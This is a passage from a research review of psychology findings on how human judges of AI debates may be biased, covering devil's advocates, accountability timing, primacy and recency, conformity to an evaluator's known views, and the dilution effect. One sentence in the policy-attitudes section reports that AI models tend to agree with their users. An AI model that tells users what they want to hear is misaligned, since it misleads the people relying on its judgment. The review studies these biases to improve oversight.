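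### The case for each source

The case for self-generated counterarguments rests on the premise that people more readily believe reasons they thought of themselves. In *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting* (1997), some participants explained an outcome and others read an explanation of it. After learning that the outcome was not real, those who had written their own explanation still considered it more likely than the readers did, even when the supplied explanations were better. Müller likewise found that arguments for helping other people were more persuasive to those who wrote them than to those who read them, particularly when the arguments came easily.

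It is less clear that judges can think of good reasons against their own view. Koriat and colleagues' participants found this hard, and Trouche and colleagues' participants rarely corrected a wrong answer while defending it. People can also keep a mistaken view because they trust their own reasons for it. In the 1997 experiments, people who had written an explanation later thought of fewer reasons against it than people who had read one.

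The first argument for relying on an opponent is that an opponent has a reason to present the side that would otherwise be missing. Brenner and colleagues' students did not make up for a missing side themselves. Thibaut and Walker's research programme included an experiment in which participants played lawyers and paid for each fact they uncovered. When only a quarter of the facts favoured their client, participants whose reward depended on winning bought more facts than those whose reward depended on helping the judge. Diamond and Zeisel doubt that busy lawyers would behave this way, since they could put their effort into more promising cases. This objection applies less to an AI debater that has only one debate to win.

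The judge must then give the opponent's arguments a fair hearing. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them and judge them to be weaker. Distrust of the speaker may matter less. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments in much the same way whether they came from a trusted or a distrusted source. They compare this to a mathematical proof, which a competent audience can check even if a dishonest person presents it. However, the judge may have no way to check a factual claim, such as that screening would save 40 lives a year.

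The case also assumes that the opponent's choice of arguments does not mislead the judge, and this is its weakest part. Damaska points out that each party leaves out evidence that does not help it, and that both may want to leave out the same thing. In the hospital debate, neither side has much reason to mention that the hospital could split the money between screening and treatment. A judge who only weighs the two speeches will miss that possibility, so it makes sense to ask judges what neither debater has mentioned.

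No published experiment appears to have compared the two sources of counterarguments among people judging a debate. The 1997 experiments and Müller's come closest, but their participants wrote or read reasons for a conclusion, not objections to a view they held. To make the comparison, researchers could have some judges write objections to the side they favour, then give each set to another judge with the same leaning. Both judges would have the same objections, so any difference between the judges would come from one of them having written the objections. A third group would hear only the debate. Researchers would need to run all three groups in both speaking orders to see whether either source reduces the order gap.

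### Opponents with assigned sides

AI debaters often argue whichever side the researchers give them, so they resemble devil's advocates more than sincere dissenters. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that telling the judge a debater agrees with its assigned side would not help much.

But a debate judge differs from Nemeth's participants, who belonged to a group with a preferred answer and saw one person attack it. The judge hears two speakers with assigned sides, so any tendency to take assigned speakers less seriously might affect both sides equally. *How to Make the Best Decisions* also suggests that people engage less with a devil's advocate because they cannot change the mind of someone playing a part, but a judge is not trying to change the debaters' minds. The tavern experiment is a closer match because its judges only listened, and opposing speakers did help those who expected guilt.

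Evidence from real courts may be too encouraging about AI debates. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that taking an adversarial role shifts lawyers' own views of a case towards the side they represent. A lawyer may therefore seem more sincere than an AI debater that the judge knows would have argued the other side just as readily.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI debates is that a devil's advocate can lead people to defend the view they already hold. A judge who favours treatment before the debate might respond to the speaker for screening by thinking of more reasons for treatment. Asking the judge to give one or two reasons against treatment, or to rate the strength of the case for screening, would take little time and avoid the problem with long lists. Nobody appears to have tested whether such requests work when the judge knows the opponent was assigned a side.

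## Accountability before or after the evidence, and postponing judgment

Judges may look for counterarguments without being told to if they expect to need them. Someone who must defend a verdict in favor of screening to a hospital board has a reason to anticipate the board's objections. Psychologists call this expectation of having to justify a judgment to others "accountability". Researchers can announce it before the judge sees the evidence (pre-exposure accountability) or only afterwards (post-exposure accountability), and the timing has made a large difference to primacy. Warnings and breaks are instead meant to delay the judge's first opinion.

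### The murder-trial experiment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the main experiment in 1983. Participants went through the evidence from a simulated murder trial and then judged whether the defendant was guilty. Some saw the prosecution's evidence first, some saw the defence's first, and others saw the two mixed together. One group did not expect to justify their judgments. A second group learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify them, and a third learned this only afterwards.

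Participants who were not held accountable gave too much weight to the evidence they saw first. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that accountability eliminated this primacy effect and improved participants' memory of the evidence. But according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 essay by Tetlock, people processed the evidence with less bias only if they knew they were accountable before they saw it. Participants who found out afterwards still showed the primacy effect.

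Telling participants early that they were accountable seems to have changed how they took in the evidence as well as what they were willing to report. Accountable judges might choose ratings near the middle of the scale because these are easier to defend, which would shrink the order gap even if nobody thought harder about the case. However, participants who learned late that they were accountable had the same reason to choose middle ratings, and they still showed primacy.

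Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, explain the result by saying that accountable participants were more willing to pay attention to all the evidence and to revise their first impression when later evidence contradicted it. They call this way of thinking preemptive self-criticism, which means anticipating the objections of an audience whose views are unknown while still forming one's own.

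Telling people after they have read the evidence that they must justify their judgment may fail to reduce bias, because the bias arises while they are reading. Suppose a juror reads about the defendant's motive and begins to suspect him. A neighbour then testifies that the defendant was at home that evening. The juror wonders whether the neighbour has confused two evenings, and remembers the alibi as weak. If the juror learns afterwards that they must justify their verdict, they can go back over the case from memory, but they remember a strong motive and a weak alibi.

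Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, found this kind of distortion in three experiments. People who had formed a good or bad first impression of an option rated later information about it in line with that impression. Bond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers arranged information about two brands so that one took an early lead. About 70% of participants then chose that brand.

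The improvement in memory fits this account but does not prove it. Accountable participants may have worked harder, which could have improved both their memory and their judgment. Hirt and Markman's football study showed that predictions can lose their bias while recall stays lopsided.

### Does early accountability also improve accuracy?

Removing primacy made verdicts depend less on the order of the evidence, but the murder was invented, so the verdicts could not be checked for accuracy. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) used the same three conditions in a task that had right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and predicted their answers to another 16. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their responses made more accurate predictions than either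 of the other groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

The group that learned early also described the test-takers in more complex terms. Researchers score this integrative complexity from 1 to 7, based on how many distinct considerations a person mentions and how far they connect them. Tetlock and colleagues give examples from answers about capital punishment. Someone who simply calls it barbaric scores 1. Someone torn between wanting to punish terrible crimes and fearing the execution of an innocent person scores 3. Someone who explains why victims and criminals see the matter differently, and then supports the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is certain, scores 5.

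Tetlock and Boettger report that more complex thinking statistically accounted for the gains in accuracy and confidence. But the researchers did not assign people to think in more or less complex ways, so something else that varied with complexity, such as effort, could have produced the gains. Complex thinking also does not help in every task, because an accountable judge may try to find a use for irrelevant details. Tetlock and Kim did not vary the order of the evidence, so their experiment supports the importance of timing but is not a second test of primacy.

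Kruglanski and Freund (1983) studied what makes people stop considering alternatives and settle on an answer. They found that primacy, the influence of first impressions, was stronger when participants had to hurry and weaker when they expected others to evaluate their judgments. The influence of ethnic stereotypes and anchors followed the same pattern. Tetlock and Mellers cite this work in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* as evidence that accountability makes people take evidence against their hypothesis more seriously. The findings also suggest that time pressure works against accountability's effect on primacy, for example when a judge must explain each verdict but has only two minutes to reach it.

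### What kind of audience helps

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the conditions under which accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thought. One condition is that people learn they will be accountable before they form an opinion. Once they have committed to a position, they tend to defend it, so announcing accountability even halfway through a debate may be too late if the judge has already picked a side.

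The audience's views should also be unknown, because people who know them can simply agree. Tetlock's 1985 essay recommended more research on multiple advocacy, a scheme much like a debate, in which advocates from different parts of an organisation argue in front of its leaders. The leaders hide their own views from the advocates, but for accountability to help the judge of an AI debate, the judge must not know what the evaluator thinks.

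Lerner and Tetlock's next two conditions are that the audience is reasonably well informed and that it cares about accuracy. If the evaluator of the hospital debate knows nothing about screening, the judge can get away with a superficial explanation. If the evaluator knows the subject but only wants a verdict that will please donors, the judge has more reason to find a popular argument than to check whether it is sound. The audience also needs a legitimate reason to ask for an explanation. People who see the questions as prying or controlling may resent having to answer and put their effort into resisting.

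The remaining condition is that the audience cares more about how people reached their judgment than about which judgment they reached. O'Brien (2009), in *Recipe for Bias*, applied this research to prosecutors. She describes a study in which people accountable for the results of their decisions defended those decisions stubbornly, while people accountable only for their decision process considered the alternatives more thoroughly. One possible reason is that answering for the process is less stressful, because people can control how carefully they investigate but cannot guarantee a good result.

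*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* complicates this last condition. It reports on a tournament in which more than 1,000 people made forecasts over ten months. Those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the difference grew with time. Those who answered for both were also more accurate than those who answered only for their reasoning. The forecasters made many predictions and could learn from the results, unlike participants who make a single decision in a laboratory.

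This option is not available for debates about values, because no later event will show whether the hospital should have valued early detection over treating people who were already ill. An evaluator can only examine the judge's reasoning. Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that accountability for reasoning turns into a ritual, in which people work on convincing their superiors that an analysis was rigorous instead of on the analysis itself.

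### How well the conditions have held up

Aleksovska et al. (2019) reviewed 266 experiments on accountability from 2016 or earlier, drawn from 211 studies. The most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide. This fits the idea that accountability makes people work harder, but it also means that extra time alone might explain some reductions in primacy. The experiments cover subjects as varied as wage bargaining, audits and job interviews, so even a collection this large provides little evidence about order effects in particular.

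In one newer experiment, accountability met most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions and still did not remove a bias. Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001), in *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, showed 63 students a re-enactment of a police interrogation that ended in a disputed confession. The camera either focused on the suspect or showed the suspect and the detective equally. Earlier studies had found that people consider a confession more voluntary when the camera focuses on the suspect. Before watching, about half the students were told that they would have to explain their judgment to a local judge, and they believed it enough to write down the appointment.

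These students processed the confession more carefully than the others, but the camera angle still affected their judgments. Lassiter and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer as well as ratings, so students could not avoid the question by choosing the middle of a scale. The researchers had already found that the bias was just as strong among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and that a warning did not remove it.

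Accountability therefore seems to reduce biases that come from too little thought, but to work less well on those that affect what people perceive. Primacy could be either kind. A judge whose attention fades can correct this by trying harder, but one who interprets the second speech in light of the first may have no sign of the bias. The murder-trial result suggests that early accountability can help even in the second case, but the experiment did not separate the two causes.

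In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability almost always influences decisions, but that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* reports the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's point that Tetlock's participants had no personal interest in the result and no strong emotions about it. Accountability would have less influence on a judge whose relatives are waiting for treatment than on a student reading about an invented murder.

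### Warnings and suspended judgment

Accountability gives people a reason to keep an open mind, but they can also simply be warned to keep one. Luchins (1957) tried both warnings and interruptions in *Experimental Attempts to Minimize the Impact of First Impressions*. He used two paragraphs about a boy named Jim, who is sociable in one and keeps to himself in the other. People who read them without interruption tended to describe Jim as he appeared in the first paragraph. Warning people about the dangers of first impressions reduced this primacy effect. When people did an unrelated task between the paragraphs, such as arithmetic, the second paragraph tended to influence them more than the first, so the interruption replaced primacy with recency.

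Warnings have appeared less effective in mock trials. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes an experiment by Carlson and Russo in which 126 students read about a civil case and 122 read about a criminal one. All first watched a 20-minute video, made for real jurors in Wisconsin, that asked them not to form hasty opinions. Their early leanings still affected how they viewed new evidence. A press release on Newswise adds that 85% of prospective jurors in a courthouse distorted the evidence in this way, and that their distortion was about twice as large as the students'. The distortion grew as jurors became more confident in the side they favoured.

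Every student saw the video, so the experiment cannot show whether the distortion would have been worse without it. The courts' usual request to suspend judgment still left a substantial bias. Luchins's readers could act on his warning within a minute or two, whereas a juror has to resist forming an opinion through opening arguments and several witnesses.

An early leaning does not always decide the final verdict. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* describes a mock trial in which people who saw only the evidence for guilt in the first half leaned strongly towards conviction at the halfway point. After they also saw the evidence for innocence, 32% of them voted to convict, compared with 40% of people who saw the two kinds of evidence in a balanced order. The researchers had expected the early leanings to harden, but the later evidence had more influence.

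These results are compatible with Carlson and Russo's. Jurors can bias their interpretation of a late witness towards the side they already prefer and still give that witness more weight than the first, whom they remember less clearly. Whether primacy or recency is stronger overall depends on the details. *Witnesses and Their Testimony* reports a simulated trial that kept the structure of a criminal case. Jurors gave the most guilty verdicts when the strongest witnesses for guilt came first.

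### One verdict at the end

Researchers can also postpone judgment by asking for it less often. This may reduce recency, which Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors showed only when they had to judge after every piece of evidence. In other tasks, however, asking only once has produced primacy.

Hendrick and Costantini (1970), in *Number averaging behavior*, read sets of six numbers aloud to 17 students, one number every two seconds, and asked for the average only at the end. Each set contained three numbers between 100 and 200 and three between 5 and 50, and the true average was always 95.8. The students' guesses averaged 101.7 when the high numbers came first and 85.1 when the low numbers came first. The students gave too much weight to the early numbers, and a second experiment found the same pattern. In an earlier study, another researcher asked for a new guess after every number, and the latest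 numbers had too much influence.

Numbers keep the same meaning whatever order they come in. A student who hears 188 first has no reason to interpret 17 differently, whereas Asch's students may have reinterpreted "impulsive" after hearing "envious". So primacy can occur without reinterpretation, perhaps because people pay less attention as a list goes on.

Hendrick and Costantini's summary of experiments with lists of adjectives supports this explanation. When people heard a whole list and gave one rating at the end, they showed primacy. When they had to say each word aloud, or knew they would have to recall the words, they showed recency. Both requirements made them attend to the later words without having to give an early opinion.

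A longer delay after all the evidence might also help. Duke Today's *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it Before Making an Important Decision* (2024) describes research by Sinclair, Wang and Adcock on how people evaluate a series of rewards. First impressions strongly influenced people who chose immediately and had less effect on those who chose after a night's sleep. The researchers suggest that memory combines the parts of an experience overnight. The benefit may not carry over to arguments, because a judge who waits until the next day may remember a speech's conclusion but forget the reasoning behind it.

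A delay after both speeches gives both cases time to fade from memory, but a break between them lets the first fade while the second stays fresh, which would explain why Luchins's interruption favoured the second paragraph.

### Recency and overcorrection

In the murder trial study, accountability eliminated primacy, and Tetlock mentions no reversal to recency in his later accounts. If accountability only made people pay more attention to later evidence, it should have turned primacy into recency, as saying the words aloud did. People who expect to be questioned about the whole case may also keep the early evidence in mind.

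Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, tested whether accountability can also reduce recency. Participants judged whether a company was likely to stay in business after seeing favourable and unfavourable evidence in different orders. Business students who were not accountable gave too much weight to the latest evidence, and accountability reduced this bias. Professional auditors showed no recency even when they were not held accountable, possibly because they are used to having others review their work. Kennedy argues that accountability helps when a bias comes from lack of effort, which could be true of recency as well as primacy.

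Early accountability is therefore the only remedy discussed here with experimental support against both primacy and recency, though the support for each comes mainly from one or two experiments. There is no comparable evidence that announcing accountability after the evidence reduces primacy, and in the murder trial it did not. A break between the two sides can reduce primacy but risks producing recency. Asking for a single verdict at the end avoids the recency that comes from repeated judgments but can result in primacy instead.

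Tetlock, Mitchell and Murray, in *The Challenge of Debiasing Personnel Decisions*, warn employers that attempts to remove bias can correct too much as well as too little. In a debate, overcorrection is easy to miss if researchers report only the size of the order gap. The invented debate used earlier had a 12-point gap favouring the first speaker. Suppose that, with a break between the speeches, 50% of judges favour side A when it speaks first and 58% when it speaks second. The gap has shrunk to 8 points, but it now favours the second speaker.

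The same break would do more harm with judges who already favour the last speaker. If it again shifted the gap by 20 points towards the last speaker, their recency gap would grow from 5 points to 25. Researchers would therefore need to measure the direction of the order effect, with the same kind of debate and the same number of requested verdicts, before deciding whether to add a break.

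## Judges who know what their evaluator thinks

If the hospital's board has made clear that it wants to fund screening, a judge can choose screening and need little defence for that verdict, however strong the case for treatment was. A judge who has already given a verdict may instead concentrate on defending it. Tetlock and colleagues tested when people respond to accountability in these two ways and when they turn to preemptive self-criticism.

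### Three ways of coping with accountability

The researchers asked 325 students about four policy issues: affirmative action quotas, charging tuition at the University of California, a freeze on new nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Students had five minutes to write their thoughts on each issue. They also rated each policy on seven-point scales, such as foolish to wise, and the researchers turned these ratings into a score from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal).

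Some students believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another student in a taped conversation, and learned that this partner would see their ratings. The researchers described the partner as consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or said nothing about the partner's views. In each group, some students wrote their thoughts before rating the policies and others afterwards.

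| Expected partner | Thoughts first: attitude | Thoughts first: complexity | Attitude first: attitude | Attitude first: complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

Students who wrote their thoughts first and knew their partner's views moved towards those views. Compared with the anonymous students, they were 0.69 points more liberal with a liberal partner and 0.43 points more conservative with a conservative one. Tetlock and colleagues think the second shift was smaller because most of the students were liberal. They had predicted conformity, reasoning that people avoid unnecessary mental work and that agreeing with someone takes little of it. AI models also tend to agree with their users.

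Students who wrote first and did not know their partner's views could not simply agree with them. Their attitudes were close to those of the anonymous students, but their thoughts had the highest integrative complexity of any group, as expected if they were anticipating objections from both sides. The improvement was modest in absolute terms, since even this group averaged well below 3, the score for someone who is merely torn between two considerations.

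Students who rated the policies first did not shift significantly towards their partner, but those who expected to justify their ratings then wrote simpler thoughts than the anonymous students did. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering, in which people collect reasons for a position they have already committed to. They also mention a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

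The researchers also measured how one-sided each student's thoughts were, by dividing the number of thoughts on the student's more common side by the student's total. A score of 1 means every thought supported the same side. Among students who wrote their thoughts first, the average was 0.75 with an unknown partner and 0.82 with no partner. Among those who rated first, it was 0.92 with a liberal partner and 0.86 with no partner.

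Students with a conservative partner had thoughts as balanced as those of students with an unknown partner, averaging 0.74 among students who wrote first. Most students were liberal, so the conservative partner usually disagreed with them. Knowing that their evaluator disagrees with them might therefore encourage judges to consider both sides, but these students also moved towards their partner's position.

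Conformity can make an order effect look smaller without improving anyone's judgment. In the invented debate used earlier, 60% of judges favoured side A when it spoke first and 48% when it spoke second. If half of the judges adopt the evaluator's preference for side A and the rest judge as before, the figures rise to 80% and 74%. The gap falls from 12 points to 6 only because fewer judges are responding to the debate.

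### When to record a verdict

These results make it hard to choose when a judge should record a verdict. A judge who records one before thinking about the evaluator may conform less, but will then have a position to defend. A judge who does this after the first speech may listen to the second mainly for weaknesses, which would strengthen the primacy effect. Waiting until both speeches are over avoids this problem, but gives the judge the whole debate to consider what the evaluator wants to hear.

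An early verdict that the evaluator never sees might do less harm. Anonymous students wrote about equally complex thoughts whether they rated the policies before or after writing, so stating an opinion did not by itself simplify their thinking. It may still have made them somewhat more partisan. Those who rated first listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 for those who wrote first, and liberal opinions were more common in the sample.

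Early verdicts may also protect debate judges less than they protected these students. Most students probably had an opinion about capital punishment before the experiment and could report it without much thought. A judge who has never considered how a hospital should divide its funds has no opinion ready, so even a quick verdict may depend on a guess about what the evaluator would accept.

Judges may not keep an open mind even if they avoid giving a formal verdict. Carlson and Russo's mock jurors distorted evidence before reaching a verdict, and *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports the same distortion in both occupations. Accountability reduced it somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors.

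The same dilemma can arise when several judges decide together, because each judge has the others as an audience. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, accountable group members may move to the majority view whatever they first thought, which can suppress a valid minority opinion. If they have already committed to a position, they often spend the group's time justifying it.

### Do people change their minds or only their answers?

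Students who agreed with their partner may have been saying what they thought the partner wanted to hear, or they may have changed their opinions. Tetlock and colleagues favour the second explanation because the shift appeared only among students who wrote about the issues before rating them. All the students knew the partner's views before giving any ratings, so those who only wanted to please could have done so equally well in either order.

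Their thoughts also changed. Students who wrote first listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue when they expected a liberal partner, and 1.49 liberal and 0.93 conservative thoughts when they expected a conservative one. The researchers then adjusted the attitude scores for the number of thoughts on each side, in effect comparing students who had listed the same mixture. After this adjustment, the attitude shift was smaller but still present, and the difference between the two orders was no longer statistically significant.

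The analysis is consistent with students imagining their partner's perspective, thinking of more reasons on that side and partly persuading themselves. But they could instead have been rehearsing what to say in the conversation, in which case their written thoughts were no more sincere than their ratings. The shift that remained after the adjustment doesn't prove insincerity either. Students listed only two or three thoughts per issue, and counting them doesn't measure how convincing students found each one. Adjusting for such a rough measure would probably leave some of the shift even if changes in thinking had caused all of it.

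Better evidence of a real change comes from auditors. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors whether a company was likely to stay in business. Some learned the supervising partner's opinion before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it early rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments were also closer to it. Both groups knew the partner's opinion when they gave their final judgments, so a wish to please the partner cannot easily explain the difference.

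Supervisors may not notice this problem. In a second experiment, Wilks found that auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not expect those who learned the supervisor's view earlier to agree more. An evaluator who mentions a preference before a debate may likewise underestimate how much it will influence the judge's reading of the arguments.

People sometimes report judgments they do not hold. Fredholm (1998), in *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, describes research in which executives admitted knowingly raising or lowering employees' performance ratings. They often did this to avoid conflict, and they considered it a justified way to manage people. In a debate, an anonymous second verdict could expose such misreporting. It would not expose a judge who had interpreted the speeches to fit the evaluator's view, because that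 judge would give the same verdict both times.

There is also some doubt that accountability caused the students' shift. Tetlock and colleagues had no group that learned about a liberal or conservative student without expecting to talk to them, so hearing another person's opinion could have been enough to influence the ratings. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) reports an experiment that added a control group for such shifts, and the results raised questions about Tetlock's conclusion.

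### Evidence from performance ratings

Researchers have looked for the same responses in people who rate employees. An employee usually wants a high rating, so a rater who has to explain the rating to the employee has a fairly obvious idea of what the employee would prefer. Klimoski and Inks (1990), in *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, had participants act as supervisors and rate a subordinate. Some first saw the subordinate's self-rating, which was either favourable or unfavourable. According to Fredholm, participants who expected to discuss their rating face to face gave significantly higher ratings than those who did not have to justify it. Favourable self-ratings led to the highest ratings, and unfavourable ones to the lowest.

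Later experiments suggest that this pressure matters most when an honest rating would disappoint the employee. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work. When the work was moderately poor, students gave higher ratings if they expected to give feedback or saw the subordinate's self-rating, and the highest ratings when both were true. Neither had a significant effect when the work was very good. *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002) reports a similar difference among 261 students, whose ratings followed the subordinate's self-appraisal only when the work was poor. But very good work leaves less room for a higher rating, which may explain part of the difference.

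Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, tested known and unknown evaluator preferences in one experiment. Over two weeks, 247 students each played a manager and watched videos of four subordinates. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the proportion of good and bad incidents in the videos, so they could measure how accurate the ratings were. Some students expected to justify their ratings to the experimenter, and others rated anonymously.

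Fredholm reports that accountable students paid closer attention to the videos and took more and better notes. Accountable students who had no information about what their superiors wanted gave the most accurate ratings. Other students learned that earlier ratings had been too low, which implied that they should give higher ones. Accountability made them more likely to do so, so closer attention did not keep them from conforming. Accountability had no such effect on students who learned that earlier raters had underrated women, possibly because they would have found it hard to justify raising only women's ratings.

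The harm from knowing an evaluator's opinion seems easier to reproduce than the benefit of answering to an evaluator whose opinion is unknown. *The social context of accountability* reports an experiment in which 191 women rated an interviewer. Accountable participants who heard that the supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively gave lower and less accurate ratings. Accountable participants who had not heard the supervisor's opinion were expected to think in more complex ways and distinguish better between the interviewer's strengths and weaknesses, but the results supported neither prediction. Fredholm discusses a similar result by Corrigan and suggests that accountability may have been too weak to help. Participants answered to an instructor in charge of 1,200 students, and nobody warned them that the instructor would challenge their ratings.

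In Fredholm's own experiment, students watched a 15-minute lecture by a teaching assistant, and all of them expected to discuss their ratings with the assistant. Some also expected a faculty member to review the ratings, and others expected to explain them to the faculty member in person. Accountability to the faculty member made the overall level of the ratings more accurate and improved students' memory of what the lecturer had done. A reviewer whose opinion is unknown may therefore counteract some of the pressure from someone with an obvious interest in the result.

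### Managers and inferred preferences

Research on auditors suggests that knowing a reviewer's preference can also reduce the effort people put into a judgment. Bagley (2007), in *Evaluation Apprehension*, describes an experiment by Turner in which auditors examined less evidence when their reviewer favoured trusting the client's explanations. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, auditors who saw the reviewer's assessment of a risk put less effort into their own assessment and moved it towards the reviewer's. These auditors seem to have used the reviewer's opinion as a shortcut, unlike the students in the policy experiment, who moved towards their partner's opinion only after writing about the issues.

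People can also infer what an audience wants without anyone telling them. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) tested this with employees of several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. The employees first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Accountability led account managers and researchers to rely more on the data, but led members of the creative departments to rely on it less. Each group apparently moved towards the way of deciding its own superiors respected.

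Accountability also made the employees more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. A judge's confidence is therefore a poor sign that accountability has improved the verdict. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that an audience's views are unknown just because the audience has not stated them. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, describe accountability as a state of mind in which people respond to what they think others expect. In the hospital debate, an accountant and a nurse might each assume that the evaluator shares their profession's priorities, and accountability could then push their verdicts further apart.

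Asking judges to justify only their reasoning might not solve this problem, since the employees conformed to a method as well as a conclusion. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* reports that people held accountable for their decision process were more likely to follow rules too closely, while those held accountable for results were more likely to depart from rules too far. A judge who believes the evaluator values cost-benefit calculations may therefore produce one even when the main disagreement is about whose suffering should matter most.

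### When people stay independent

Judges do not always follow a preference they know about. Bagley cites two experiments in which auditors had to consider both a client who wanted lower fees and a partner in their own firm. The client's pressure influenced how they planned the audit, but the partner's preference had no significant effect. The person who formally reviews a judgment may therefore have less influence than someone else the judge wants to please.

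People's goals can also change how they respond to an audience. In an experiment on business decisions, researchers used a priming task to focus participants either on being accurate or on getting along with others. Participants then learned that another member of their group favoured a poor solution, and some expected to explain their own decision to that person. Those who were focused on accuracy and expected to explain themselves were more independent and made better decisions than everyone else.

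The other participants tended to conform, including those focused on accuracy who did not expect to explain themselves. Removing accountability would therefore not be enough to protect a judge who already knows the evaluator's opinion. If the evaluator cannot hide that opinion, it may be better to keep the judge accountable and make clear that accuracy matters more than agreement. In a debate about values, where no verdict is known to be correct, the evaluator could instead ask for an accurate account of both sides' arguments, including the strongest argument against the evaluator's view.

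## Accountability and irrelevant information

Accountability can make judgments worse even when judges do not know their evaluator's view and so cannot simply adopt it. People who expect to justify a judgment tend to use more of the available information, including irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger found that this can make a bias worse.

In the dilution effect, irrelevant information weakens a justified prediction. Suppose the prosecution's evidence has taken a juror from even odds of guilt to four to one, a probability of 80%. A witness then mentions that the defendant likes bright clothes, which is equally likely whether he is guilty or innocent. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds by one, so they should stay at four to one. A juror who averages the strengths of the two pieces of evidence, four and one, ends up at 2.5 to one, or about 71%.

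### Predicting a student's grades

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict the grade point average of a fictional student called Robert. One group learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. A second group also read irrelevant facts, such as that Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. A third group instead read facts that supported the study hours, such as that the hard-working Robert found his courses extremely interesting. A fourth read facts that contradicted them, such as that the hard-working Robert found his courses boring.

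Before reading anything, half the students in each group knew that researchers would interview them about how people use information to form impressions. These students signed a form allowing the interview to be taped. The other half believed that nobody could trace their answers to them. The researchers told everyone that the information might not be useful, and that anyone who found it useless should predict 3.0, roughly the average at their university. The results therefore show how far each group's predictions were from 3.0, in either direction.

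The irrelevant facts cut this distance from 0.575 to 0.315 grade points without accountability and from 0.62 to 0.11 with it, so the accountable students' predictions hardly depended on how much Robert studied.

The same students also judged how likely a psychotherapy patient, David, was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 with 6 as the average likelihood. The relevant facts were either that he had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, or that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. The irrelevant facts included his IQ of 110 and a back injury from skiing. The figures below are the average distances from the midpoint in both tasks.

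| Facts given | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse, not accountable | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| With contradicting facts | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Irrelevant facts removed 82% of the distance among accountable students in both tasks. Among students who were not held accountable, they removed 45% in one task and 38% in the other. Accountability significantly increased dilution in both tasks, although each average comes from only 20 people.

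The researchers checked that the irrelevant facts really were irrelevant. They used a fact only if at least 80% of 45 other students rated it as having no predictive value in a pretest. Another 15 students considered the facts together, in case they were predictive in combination. A further 40 checked that the facts did not suggest an average student or an average patient, because if they had, moving towards the midpoint would have been the right response.

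### Why this is not just caution

Accountable students were willing to make bold predictions when they thought the evidence justified them. When they had only relevant facts, their predictions were slightly more extreme than those of the other students. When they also had supporting facts, they went further from the midpoint, by a full point in the abuse task. If they had only been choosing safe predictions near the middle of the scale, they would have been more moderate whatever they had read.

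Accountable students were much worse at deciding which evidence mattered. In the grade task, they moderated their predictions almost as much when they learned that Robert was cheerful and played tennis as when they learned something that contradicted his study habits. In the abuse task, students who were not accountable distinguished clearly between irrelevant and contradicting facts (1.45 against 0.15), while accountable students distinguished between them much less (0.45 against 0.25).

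The students' written thoughts help explain this. They had five minutes to write down their impressions before predicting, and accountable students worked hard to find a use for the irrelevant facts. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness for superficiality, and a third concluded from his tennis that he had plenty of energy for studying.

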